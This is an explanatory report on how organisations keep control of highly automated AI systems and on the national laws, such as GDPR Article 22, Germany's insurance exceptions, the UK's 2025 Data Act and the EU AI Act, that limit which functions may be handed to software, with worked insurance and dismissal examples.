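# Keeping control of highly automated AI systems, and the national laws that limit what may be handed to them

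## What it means to control an automated system and to hand over a function

Control of an automated system means that a person, or some other agent outside the system, can find out what the system is doing and change it. Automated systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) now score borrowers, rank job applicants, read medical scans, steer vehicles and do office work. Each of these jobs consists of functions, which are separable pieces of work that a person or a machine can perform, such as gathering data, ranking options, deciding or acting. An organisation that moves a function from a person to an AI system has to know whether someone can still observe the system, stop it and take over, and whether local law allows the move. For example, a clinic that can reliably switch off a diagnostic program still breaks the law if it lets the program do what only a physician may do.

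Automated systems have become harder to control as they have advanced. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace this change from the steam engine, whose operator worked the valves by hand, to the industrial robots of the mid-20th century, which followed sequences that engineers had written in advance. An operator could change such a robot's behaviour by changing its code. Systems that learn their behaviour from data have no comparable instructions to read and correct, and some act faster than a person can react.

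### Controllability and its two conditions

The main international text on the subject is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200. ISO and IEC write voluntary international technical standards, IEC for electrical and electronic technology and ISO for most other fields. TS 8200 is not legally binding by itself, but a contract or a regulator can refer to it.

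ISO and IEC define controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in the system's functioning. A controller is an authorised human, or another external agent, that performs a control. (European data-protection law uses the same word for the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, which is a different role.) A system has the property if it meets two conditions:

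- It can represent its states to the controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- It can accept the controller's instructions and execute them, so that its state changes.

A state here is a stage of operation that shows in the system's internal parameters and observable behaviour. A lending program might be scoring an application, waiting for documents, or suspended. The controller can learn the state by querying the system, receiving signals from it, or, with a physical machine, watching it move.

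Control requires being able to observe a system and to intervene in it, and a person may have only one of these abilities. A bank clerk may see every refusal on a screen but have no command to hold one back. If the clerk has a stop button but the screen is blank, they will press the button too late or for no reason.

Modern AI makes the first condition hard to meet in full. Designers should identify a system's states during development, but TS 8200 acknowledges that nobody can determine all the possible outputs of a deep learning model (a many-layered neural network trained on data) in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. ISO and IEC nevertheless recommend controllability especially for systems whose workings nobody can fully explain or verify. These positions are in some tension, since a controller who relies on a list of states will sometimes meet one that is missing from it.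 The definitions reduce the problem by counting uncertain states as unsafe, so a controller who cannot tell what state the system is in should treat it as unsafe.

Instructions enter the system at control points, which are the parts of its interface where someone can apply a control. A control point may be a switch, a software function or a signal receiver. A span of control is the subset of control points that serves one purpose. In a bank, a loan officer's span might cover a single application, while the head of credit can suspend the whole model. TS 8200 treats control as effective only if the controller uses the right span, the control works as intended, and its side effects are acceptable.

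A controller engages control by taking over a set of control points and disengages it by releasing them. Together, these processes make up a transfer of control, or handover, in either direction between person and machine. A transfer moves only the control points. The new controller may not have used them yet, so a person who has formally taken over a car has not necessarily touched the brake. If the timing is bad, the old controller may let go before the new one takes over, which is why engineers design and test the handover itself.

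### Safe, unsafe and out of control

In TS 8200, a safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe. The worst is the out-of-control state, in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible control instructions. A broken communication link, a defect, a shortage of resources or a security problem can cause it.

Whether a system is safe is separate from whether it works. ISO and IEC give the example of an AI system that evaluates credit applications and blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant will not repay. The system has failed to operate as specified, but it has not entered an unsafe state, because the lender can still observe and command it and nothing dangerous has followed. A lending program can also process applications correctly while it is out of control, for example because its link to the stop command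 has failed.

The credit example works only if the consequences that count are those for the system and its operator. Someone who needed the loan to keep a home would call the refusal an unwanted consequence, and by the wording of the definition that person has a point. Much of the law on automated decisions exists to protect the people those decisions affect, and a wrongful refusal is the sort of event it addresses. An engineer's finding that a system fails safely is therefore no evidence that its decisions are lawful.

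Stopping a system also does not undo what it has done. A reset can return a program to an earlier state, but TS 8200 warns that some changes to a system's surroundings are irreversible, especially in fields such as manufacturing and material processing. Similarly, a reset cannot restore a house purchase that someone lost because of a refusal letter.

### What "highly automated" means

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) defines a process or system as automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. A system is heteronomous if it is constrained by external intervention, control or oversight, and autonomous only if it can modify its own goal or its intended domain of use without any of these. European standards bodies adopted the standard unchanged in June 2023 as EN ISO/IEC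 22989, and the national standards organisations of 34 countries must implement that edition.

Table 1 of the standard turns these terms into a scale. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of AI risks for standards writers, reproduces that scale. The lending examples below do not come from the standard.

| Level | Name | Who does what | In a lending department |
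|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | The operator fully controls the system | An officer works through each file by hand |
| 1 | Assistance | The system assists an operator | Software calculates the ratio of debt to income |
| 2 | Partial automation | Some sub-functions run by themselves while an external agent keeps control | Software fetches records and scores them; the officer runs the rest |
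| 3 | Conditional automation | The system sustains a specific performance while an external agent stands ready to take over | Software handles applications with an officer on call |
| 4 | High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without external intervention | Software decides small loans alone |
| 5 | Full automation | The system performs its entire mission without external intervention | Software decides every loan |
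| 6 | Autonomy | The system can also change its goals or domain of use | Software starts selling insurance on its own initiative |

In the strict sense, a "highly automated" system is one at level 4, which does a part of the work that people chose beforehand, without anyone stepping in. Systems at levels 0 to 5 are all heteronomous, meaning subject to outside control. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, the similar scale that American road regulators use for cars, defines level 4 differently, as a car that does all of the driving within a limited area.

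A system's level of automation does not by itself determine how controllable it is. A level 5 system with a well-tested stop command can be easier to stop than a level 2 system whose stop command is broken. ISO and IEC regard controllability as important at every level.

The word "autonomous" causes more trouble, because experts disagree about what it means and laws use it in their own ways. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a German digital research institute, contains the objection that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts several others, in which people set the goal and the system only finds its own way there. It also quotes the European Union's machinery regulation, under which a mobile machine is autonomous if its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction. Many machines that fit this legal definition would count as merely automated under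 ISO/IEC 22989. The researchers Helen Smith, Kerstin Eder and Jonathan Ives want people to stop using the word for highly automated systems. TAS Functionality Node's *Hasta la vista baby* summarises their argument using the robot from the *Terminator* films, which adapts and makes decisions, but toward goals and within limits that another agent has set.

In defence studies, autonomy has yet another meaning. *Governance of artificial agency and AI value chains* (2025) defines it as the result of delegating a decision to an authorised entity, which may then act within specific boundaries. A system that follows fixed rules without deviation is automated, while one that composes and selects its own courses of action is autonomous. By this test, a learned lending model could well qualify as autonomous at level 4. The definition is useful for thinking about handovers because it ties autonomy to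 an act of delegation, and an investigator can later look up who delegated the decision and when.

Scales also leave out too much detail. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) quotes an alternative measure from the IEC's general vocabulary, which defines the degree of automation as the ratio of automatically executed functions to all functions of the system. A lending department that automates nine functions out of ten scores 90 per cent whether the tenth is filing letters or deciding to refuse a loan, although that difference is what matters most legally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) makes a related criticism about software agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in repeated steps using other programs. A single number for autonomy hides how an agent's freedom of action depends on its instructions, its access permissions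 and the surrounding code.

### Ability to intervene, oversight, and authority to decide

Technical ability to intervene, actual oversight by a person and legal authority to decide are separate things, and people often take one as proof of another. If a bank's system refuses a loan, for example, an employee may be able to reverse the refusal in the software but never review it, or may review it but lack the authority to reverse it.

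An administrator at the software supplier can reverse any credit refusal with one command, but nobody uses this ability to check anything. She never looks at applications, and the bank has not authorised her to grant credit.

Suppose a junior analyst at a bank carefully reviews applications that its software has refused. Without relying on the software's score, he finds that one refusal rests on a mistaken record. He has examined the system's work, but the applicant still gets the refusal letter because the software accepts no commands from him and the bank's rules leave the decision to somebody else. His position shows why TS 8200 treats controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight.

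Finally, the credit manager holds the authority, because the bank's rules name her as the person who decides. She signs each batch of refusals, so on paper a human decided every case. But she has not opened the files, and her screen does not let her remove an individual case from a batch.

The bank fully controls the refusal only when the same person, or a few people who work together, can see the case, change the result and answer for it. Lawyers often call this meaningful human involvement, which means review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. Liu and Xu require something similar, which they call "meaningful human control", a phrase that came from the debate on autonomous weapons and has no universally accepted definition. For them, people must understand how the system reaches decisions, be able to correct it effectively, and remain traceable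 as the responsible parties; a right to operate it is not enough. They add a practical test from medicine, that if a physician disputes an AI diagnosis, the system must allow a change and the changed result must take effect.

Talk about automation levels can hide these differences too. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) gives the example of a model that sorts patients in an overcrowded hospital and classes one of them as ineligible for emergency care. In the fully automated version, the system bars the patient. In another version, a nurse who knows the patient's history and current symptoms judges the model's output wrong and overrides it. The model and its output are the same in both versions, so the patient's protection depends on how the hospital uses the model. A nurse with two hundred such cases an hour could not review them this way.

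TS 8200 covers controllers that are not human and expressly makes no assumption about who or what is in charge. A bank could therefore satisfy both conditions of controllability with a second program that monitors and halts the first. That may be good engineering, but it does not satisfy a law that requires a human controller.

### Why laws limit transfers, and the order in which to check

Legislators commonly restrict what organisations may hand to machines for reasons of safety, accountability, dignity and professional trust, some of which can weaken over time. AI systems can perform badly on cases unlike their training data, and Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes how people who supervise automation lose awareness of the situation and, over time, their manual skill, so that they are least ready when they have to step in. A limit based on safety is no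 longer justified once the machine does better than the person it replaces, including in rare cases. On accountability, Liu and Xu argue that when people give up control completely, nobody can say who is responsible, and public trust suffers. According to bidt, the negligence behind an accident with a learning system may lie in the decision to put it on the market without adequate grounds for relying on it, and investigators must divide responsibility among operator, manufacturer and suppliers, where once there was a single driver. A statute can solve much of this problem by naming in advance who is liable. Objections based on dignity are harder to meet, since someone who believes that only a human being should decide on a prison sentence or a killing will not change their mind because the machine is accurate or its owner insured. Professional trust matters because patients and clients rely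 on a licensed person who has duties to them and can lose that licence. Functions that the law allows only a person to perform, often a licensed one, are called reserved functions.

Liu and Xu's proposal for designers sorts functions by risk. Under it, AI may decide alone in routine matters such as data entry, may propose decisions under supervision where the risk is moderate, and may only support a human decision where the risk is high, as with surgical robots. National laws set different limits, for a mixture of the reasons above.

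Anyone deciding on a transfer, or judging a past one, does best to begin by dividing the job into functions, because a law may bar a machine from deciding a refusal but not from collecting pay slips. The next step, before any engineering, is to find the legal limit on each function in each country concerned, since a stop button does not make it lawful to automate a function reserved for people. Engineers then build and test the means of taking back control of the functions that may be automated. After that, the organisation checks whether the person in charge has enough time, information, skill and authority, and can resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking. If not, it has to change the workload, the training or the mandate, or give the function back to people.

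## Dividing a job into functions and finding the legal limit on each

Engineers who decide what to automate usually divide the work into stages. The standard scheme comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), three researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. They sort the functions of a system into four stages:

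1. acquiring information
2. analysing it
3. deciding, or selecting an action
4. carrying the action out

A designer can set a different level of automation at each stage. A smoke alarm gathers and analyses information by itself but leaves the decision to evacuate to people, while a sprinkler carries out all four stages by itself. Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to choose these levels deliberately, because automation takes over some of people's work and changes the rest.

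*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) is one example of the scheme's continued use, drawing on it to divide research between scientists and AI. The scheme also has critics. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to their colleague Kaber, agree with him that models based on human information processing may describe operators of complex systems poorly and so mispredict what happens in practice. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in a paper on the STS Roundtable site, objects that the four stages still imply that full automation is the goal. Neither objection matters much for finding legal limits, because a lawyer needs an inventory of who does what, and the stages provide one even if they predict operators' behaviour badly.

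### Why organisations rarely hand over a whole job

Most jobs contain some function that an AI system cannot or may not perform. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, had two language models rate how much of each of 18,796 tasks in an American occupational database an AI agent could do. After weighting the results by employment in 146 countries, they estimate that the agents available in October 2026 could at least partly do tasks that take up 35.2 per cent of the world's working time, but could fully do tasks that take up only 2.5 per cent. A human rater who judged 300 of the tasks blind largely agreed with the models.

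They recorded four barriers to full transfer. The task may need a physical body, it may depend on personal trust, the agent may lack access to the necessary systems or places, or a law, licence or liability rule may require a person to perform the task or sign for it. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño say they rated only technical feasibility, not legal limits. But they place a radiologist's report below full delegation because a licensed radiologist must read the images and sign, so the 2.5 per cent figure probably already reflects some law.

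People's willingness to hand over work also varies by function. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students an AI agent and five everyday tasks. The students trusted the agent least when it drafted and sent an email to a professor (3.1 out of 5), and they most wanted it to ask before acting on that task (4.65). They did not react the same way when it checked which file to submit for a grade, although the stakes were higher, apparently because they could verify the answer. Some were unhappy that the agent had acted without a preview, even when they rated the result a success. The sample was small and came from one university, but *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey covering 45 scenarios from life and work, found similar preferences. Many respondents would let AI do much of a task if they kept approval or the final decision.

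American administrative law has long dealt with partial transfers of this kind. When Congress gives power to an agency, it must supply a guiding principle, and on questions of major importance it must be explicit. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) suggests similar limits for AI systems that help to govern AI, which would have specific purposes and be barred from some matters marked as non-delegable. The idea also applies to companies. An insurer that authorises software to "pay the hospital allowance where the certificate matches the claim" has handed over much less than one that authorises it to "handle claims".

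### An insurance claim in four stages

GDV's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes*, the German insurance association's 2023 comments on a draft data-protection law, gives the example of a customer whose accident insurance pays a fixed sum for each day in hospital. He claims eleven days but sends a certificate for ten. Software could settle this claim without a clerk, and the table shows how far German law allows that.

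| Stage | In this claim | May software do it alone in Germany? |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Read the claim and the certificate | Yes, within the rules on health data |
| Analysing | Compare the two and find one day without proof | Yes, unless the result effectively settles the outcome |
| Deciding | Grant ten days and refuse one | No, because the insurer does not grant the claim in full |
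| Acting | Send the notice and pay | Yes, after a valid decision |

The obstacle is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions (those without meaningful human involvement) that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Section 37 of Germany's data protection act, which DATUREX's *Automated individual decision-making including profiling* reproduces in English, makes two exceptions for insurance benefits, one for claims that the insurer grants and one for decisions under binding fee rules for medical treatment. A daily allowance does not come from fee rules, so GDV concludes that software may not decide this claim alone. If the customer had claimed ten days, the same program could have decided and paid the claim without human review.

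GDV finds this result impractical because the customer would get his money for ten days at once and could still dispute the eleventh. An insurer might instead let the software pay for the ten days and send the eleventh to a clerk. That seems sensible, although the wording of Section 37 leaves unclear whether an automatic part-payment counts as granting the request.

A stricter bill in Florida would have let insurers use AI to help process claims but required a "qualified human professional" to decide every denial of all or part of a claim. According to FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2025), it passed the state's House on 5 March 2026 and died in a Senate committee on 13 March. *Discovery Into Insurers' AI Use Should Stay Proportional* (Zaid, 2026) describes a June bulletin in which Texas's insurance department reminded companies that AI-supported decisions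 fall under the same laws on unfair practices and claims settlement as any others. Texas separately restricts automated refusals on grounds of medical necessity, but medical necessity is not at issue when the only question is how many days the certificate covers.

Courts do not always accept an organisation's own line between analysing and deciding. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency can make an automated decision just by calculating a probability, if the score is decisive for what a third party such as a lender does. The law firm Heuking (2026) concludes that scoring itself generally falls under the prohibition on automated decisions unless an exception applies. By the same reasoning, an insurer that buys fraud scores and always refuses claims that score above a certain value has probably automated the decision, even if a clerk clicks to confirm each refusal.

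A way to test for this comes from Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, who describe a system that consults a person as a program that sends queries to an outside source. A query is real only if the program can still produce more than one result after the answer. The power to stop the program does not count as a further result. Three arrangements follow from this:

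- In trivial monitoring, the clerk can release the refusal letter or stop it, and nothing else.
- In endpoint action, the software hands over once and the clerk settles the claim, for instance by choosing whether to pay ten days or eleven.
- In involved interaction, the clerk and the software go back and forth, perhaps asking the hospital for a corrected certificate on the way.

Chiodo and colleagues expect involved interaction to be the most reliable because a person can catch errors before the process ends. But the process becomes less predictable, and it is harder to explain afterwards how it reached its result. They argue that Article 22 and the EU's AI Act only partly account for these differences, so an arrangement can comply with the text of a rule and still give the person little influence.

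### Six kinds of legal limit

Once the functions are on a list, each one can go into one of six groups for each country:

1. Only a person may perform the function. Illinois, for example, forbids licensed therapists to let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with their clients.
2. A person must decide, but a machine may advise. In California, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse cover for care as medically unnecessary, though the insurer may use AI to prepare the case.
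3. The law allows automation only on listed grounds. Under Article 22 these are necessity for a contract, authorisation by EU or national law, and explicit consent, as Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* sets out.
4. The law allows automation if the affected person can obtain human review. German insurers may apply binding medical fee rules automatically on this condition.
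5. The law allows automation after an authority has approved the system, and only with a required fallback. Germany's 2021 act on driverless vehicles demands an operating permit and a vehicle that can bring itself to a safe state.
6. No special limit applies. Most insurance claims in Texas are an example.

Several limits may apply to one function. A company that relies on a contract or consent under Article 22 must also let the person obtain human review, so it must meet the conditions of both groups.

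A legal ground for automation can also be narrower than the statute's text suggests. GDV reports that German data-protection authorities do not regard automated decisions as necessary for an insurance contract, because clerks could process the same contract by hand. The authorities accept consent only if the insurer offers human review from the start as a free alternative. The contract ground cannot cover a motorist injured by the insurer's customer, because the motorist has no contract with that insurer. A legal team that lists the regulation's three grounds may therefore find that none of them works for its product.

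Someone can still be responsible for what an AI system does where no special limit applies. Erica Stanford writes in a chapter of Kerrigan's *AI, Machine Learning & Big Data* (2025) that most legal systems place responsibility on the people and companies that developed, deployed or supervised the system, who cannot disclaim it by pointing to the system's autonomy.

Legal permission is only an upper limit on what an organisation should automate. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI, assigns each task a default level of autonomy according to how well-defined it is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has performed on that type of task. These four criteria do not include whether the law permits handing the task to AI. A task with serious consequences never gets above the second of four tiers, even with a mature system.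 An AI system starts as "unproven" on any type of task it has never done, whatever its general abilities.

### Which country's law applies

Lawyers look mainly at four facts: where the organisation is established, where the affected person is, where a vehicle drives, and which authority licensed the professional involved. These can point to different countries.

The GDPR uses the first two. It covers processing by an organisation's establishment in the EU, wherever the computers are, and organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. National exceptions to the GDPR have a narrower territorial reach. On its wording, Germany's act covers private bodies that process data in Germany or through a German establishment, and some that have no establishment in Europe. A French insurer that serves German customers entirely from Paris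 apparently cannot use Section 37, although a competitor based in Germany can.

Vehicles fall under the traffic law of the place where they drive, so approval for automated driving in one country does not by itself entitle a car to drive automatically in another. Professionals remain bound by the rules of their licensing authority when they work elsewhere, and sometimes by another authority's rules as well. Most American states treat a video consultation as taking place where the patient is, so a physician usually needs a licence there as well as at home.

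In a federal country, the relevant authority may be a state. When President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would issue an order to stop states from regulating AI, the sponsor of the Florida insurance bill said the order could not block her proposal. WUSF's *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal* (2025) reports that she cited a decades-old federal law that leaves insurance regulation to the states.

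The EU AI Act, whose duties take effect in phases, reaches further than most laws. It covers providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, if they place it on the EU market, wherever they are based. It covers deployers, who use a system in their work, if they are established or located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. A Canadian company that uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Dublin is therefore covered, even if it has no office or server in Europe.

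The rule on outputs is meant to stop EU companies from avoiding the Act by sending work abroad, but its exact extent is less clear. The Act's recitals refer to output intended for use in the EU, while the operative article covers any output used there. Under the article's wording, a supplier could come under the Act because a customer forwarded a ranking to its Paris branch. Suppliers that want to stay outside the Act should state in the contract where customers may use the results, though the contract cannot override the Act if a customer ignores it.

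### Three strategies for operating in several countries

An organisation that works in several countries can apply the strictest rule everywhere, configure the system for each country, or choose not to automate the function.

Applying the strictest rule everywhere gives the organisation one process to build, test and explain. An insurer might have people decide every full or partial refusal worldwide. This takes staff time and delays decisions, even for customers whose law doesn't require a person to decide. German insurers manage more than 465 million contracts, so even a small share of refusals produces many files to review. This approach typically fails when overloaded reviewers approve whatever the software proposes, like the credit manager who signs refusals in batches.

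There may also be no single strictest rule. Florida's bill required a qualified professional, whereas a German customer's right to human intervention does not depend on a particular licence. Rules on data can differ even more. A bill in the German Bundestag's committee report *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) would ban the use of age, sex, names, addresses and bank account movements in scores that predict a person's behaviour for a contract. The ban is planned to start on 20 November 2026. A company that removed these data worldwide might make its scores less accurate in countries that allow them.

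Configuring a system for each country keeps the benefits of automation wherever the law permits them. It requires a table of rules that lawyers keep up to date, a reliable way to tell which rule applies to each case, and tests of every variant. Shared standards reduce this work. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that roughly half of the American states have adopted the same model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. But rules still differ on matters that an engineer may overlook. For example, Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws* includes a California rule that employers must keep records from automated decision systems for at least four years.

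Configured systems usually fail through wrong or outdated settings. A program may use a customer's billing address when the law depends on where she is, or a software update may restore the default settings in every country. A company that had changed its Florida settings when the House passed the bill would have enforced a rule that never became law. A ranking made under a permissive country's settings may also reach a manager in the EU and so fall under the AI Act.

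Withholding the function means that people keep doing it or the organisation does not offer the service in that country. This is the safest choice legally if the function is truly withheld, and it suits functions that only a person may perform, or countries with too few cases to justify a separate configuration. The drawbacks are the wage bill, slower service and a lack of evidence about how well the machine would have done. Under *HAIF*'s rules, the system would remain unproven for that task.

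Functions withheld from an AI system tend to become automated informally. Staff may paste files into a general chatbot, or a score meant as background information may start to determine the outcome of cases, as in the credit agency ruling. The organisation then faces the legal risks of automation without the tests and logs it would have required for an approved system.

Each function within a job can be automated to a different degree. An insurer could automate reading and comparing documents in every country, turn automatic payment on or off by country, and leave refusals to people everywhere. This limits the expensive human work to the cases where the laws are strictest and a mistake hurts the customer most.

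## Company decisions about people: dismissal, hiring, credit and similar matters

Companies use software to help decide whom to hire, dismiss or lend to, and legal systems limit this in four main ways. The EU prohibits solely automated decisions with serious effects unless an exception applies. The UK has allowed most of them since February 2026, as long as people can challenge the result. American states regulate particular kinds of decision, such as dismissals in California. China lets companies automate, but gives affected people the right to an explanation and the right to refuse.

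The same case can be decided differently under different national laws. Suppose a warehouse logs every parcel its workers scan, and software turns the logs into a weekly productivity score. One worker scores below the required minimum three weeks in a row, and the software flags her for dismissal. Her scanner was faulty in one of those weeks, but the logs do not show this. The legal question is whether the software, having gathered and analysed the information, may also decide to dismiss her and send the letter.

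### The European Union: prohibited unless an exception applies

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a dismissal by software because ending a contract has legal effects for the worker. If the warehouse's software sends the letter by itself, the employer needs one of the article's three exceptions, and none fits well. The contract exception requires the automated decision to be necessary, and on the strict view of German data-protection authorities it is not, because a manager could decide the case. Consent is weak because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. The last exception covers decisions authorised by law, but ordinary employment statutes do not authorise software to dismiss people.

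Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits such decisions or only lets people object to them, because it is worded as a right. The EU's Court of Justice answered the question on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, the ruling mentioned earlier on the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied a score.

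The court counted the score as a decision because otherwise the lender would not have known how it was produced, and the agency, which did know, would have had no duty to explain it. The test is whether a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court added that Article 22 is in principle a prohibition, so it applies even if the person concerned never invokes it.

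The ruling can also apply to warehouse dismissals. If an outside analytics company scores workers on its own account, and the warehouse dismisses nearly everyone with a low score, the analytics company may be the one making the dismissal decisions. If the warehouse calculates the scores itself, the ruling applies less directly, but a court is still likely to ask how often the manager who signs the letters departs from the scores.

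In the EU, then, the software may log scans, calculate the score, flag the worker and draft a letter, but a manager must decide before the dismissal takes effect. The manager should look at the logs, hear the worker's account of the scanner, and have the power to keep her on. National employment law often adds further requirements. A German employer must consult the works council, the elected body that represents staff, before every dismissal and must give signed notice on paper, so software could not complete the dismissal by email. For people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, an EU directive goes further than Article 22 and requires a human to take any decision to end the contract or close the account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

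The employer must tell its workers from the start what data it collects and for what purpose. If it makes decisions solely by automated means, it must also give meaningful information about their logic and consequences. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a person is entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough.

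#### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the article in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may take such decisions. It also wanted the contract exception to apply even where a person could have taken the decision. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised the proposal as a departure from a general ban. The first change would probably have little practical effect, since the exceptions stay the same and the court already treats them as exceptions to a prohibition. The second would remove the main obstacle to using the contract exception for credit and recruitment. It is less clear that it would help with dismissals, since ending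 a contract is not obviously part of performing it.

The Council, in which the member states' governments negotiate, has changed its position at least once. According to the German news report *Datenschutz-Reform*, a first draft from February 2026 deleted the Commission's proposal on automated decisions. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A compromise text of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), appears to keep the wording about a person's right but reverse part of the Commission's second change. Under its recital 38, an organisation may automate a decision that a person could also take, and should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

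The Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). A summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, covers the mandate's changes on personal data, research, cookies and incident reports but does not mention automated decisions, so the May draft is not a safe guide to the final wording. That wording is in the mandate itself, Council document 14756/26, which White links to in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026).

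The European Parliament has not yet adopted its own position, but plans to do so in February, according to Rudl. A joint draft report by two of its committees in June largely preserved the existing safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Talks between the two institutions can start only after Parliament has voted, and the current Article 22 applies until they finish.

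#### For and against the EU model

The argument for a prohibition is that it protects people who never complain. A dismissed warehouse worker has to find another job, may not know that software made the decision, and may not be able to afford a lawyer. Under Article 22, the employer has to determine whether the decision is legal before it dismisses anyone.

Critics can reply that the article covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an employer can escape it by adding a manager who approves every flag, which costs money and gives the worker nothing. Regulators would then have to prove that the manager's review was empty, and they seldom see it happen. The prohibition also catches decisions that people would like to have quickly, such as the hospital allowance in the German insurers' example. This second objection is stronger for credit and insurance than for dismissals, where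 nobody benefits from an answer in seconds.

### The United Kingdom: allowed with a right to challenge

Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, including Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Companies may now take solely automated decisions with significant effects on most of the legal grounds in data-protection law, including their own legitimate interests. Two restrictions remain. One covers decisions that rely on a new ground called "recognised legitimate interest", a set of purposes that the law approves in advance. The other covers decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity or trade union membership.

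For every such decision, the organisation must inform the person about it and enable her to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can add to these safeguards by regulation if both Houses of Parliament approve, and can also specify which cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

Data-protection law therefore allows the software to dismiss the worker if the warehouse's score uses only scan rates. The employer must tell her about the automated decision and have a person look at the case if she asks. But productivity scores can easily include sensitive data. If the software lowers a worker's target because of a back injury or pregnancy, or counts sick days, the decision rests partly on health data. The employer then needs either her explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contractual need or legal authority. An ordinary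 warehouse is unlikely to have either, so a manager has to decide.

Unfair dismissal rules also limit what the employer can do. An employee with at least two years' service (six months from January 2027) can bring a claim if the employer had no fair reason or did not follow a fair procedure. Tribunals expect warnings, a meeting and an appeal in most cases of poor performance. An employer that let software send the dismissal letter would probably lose, even if it had complied with Article 22C.

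#### When a person's involvement counts

The Act says little about what makes a person's involvement "meaningful", apart from telling organisations to consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has filled in the details in draft guidance dated 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. It was still a draft in June. According to the guidance, the reviewer should:

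- assess the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- consider the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer has to do this for each person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. The ICO also wants organisations to record what the reviewer did.

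Two of the regulator's examples resemble the warehouse. In one, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets his pay for each shift without human review. The regulator counts this as automated decision-making. In the other, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and there is meaningful involvement because the HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. If the warehouse manager also reviews the data and makes the decision, the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply.

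Employers may try to exploit a weakness in the guidance. The ICO does not treat the automatic application of a simple rule as a decision by the system if a person set the rule in advance, as when a shop's software rejects a type of payment card. An employer could argue that "three weeks below 80 scans an hour means dismissal" is such a rule. The argument should fail, because the rule evaluates how an individual works and the Act contains no exception for simple rules. But applying a rule can be hard to distinguish from evaluating a person, and the final guidance would be better with a dismissal example that shows the difference.

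The main attraction of the UK model is that it suits large numbers of routine decisions. A lender can approve or refuse a small loan at once, and the few customers who disagree get more attention from a person than a reviewer with hundreds of files a day could give them. The drawback is that the person affected has to act first, after she has already lost something. The warehouse worker stays dismissed while she writes her objection, and the manager who hears it has a reason to defend what the company has already done. Whether people use the right therefore matters more than its wording, and many of those with the least time and money will not use it.

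### The United States: separate rules by state and type of decision

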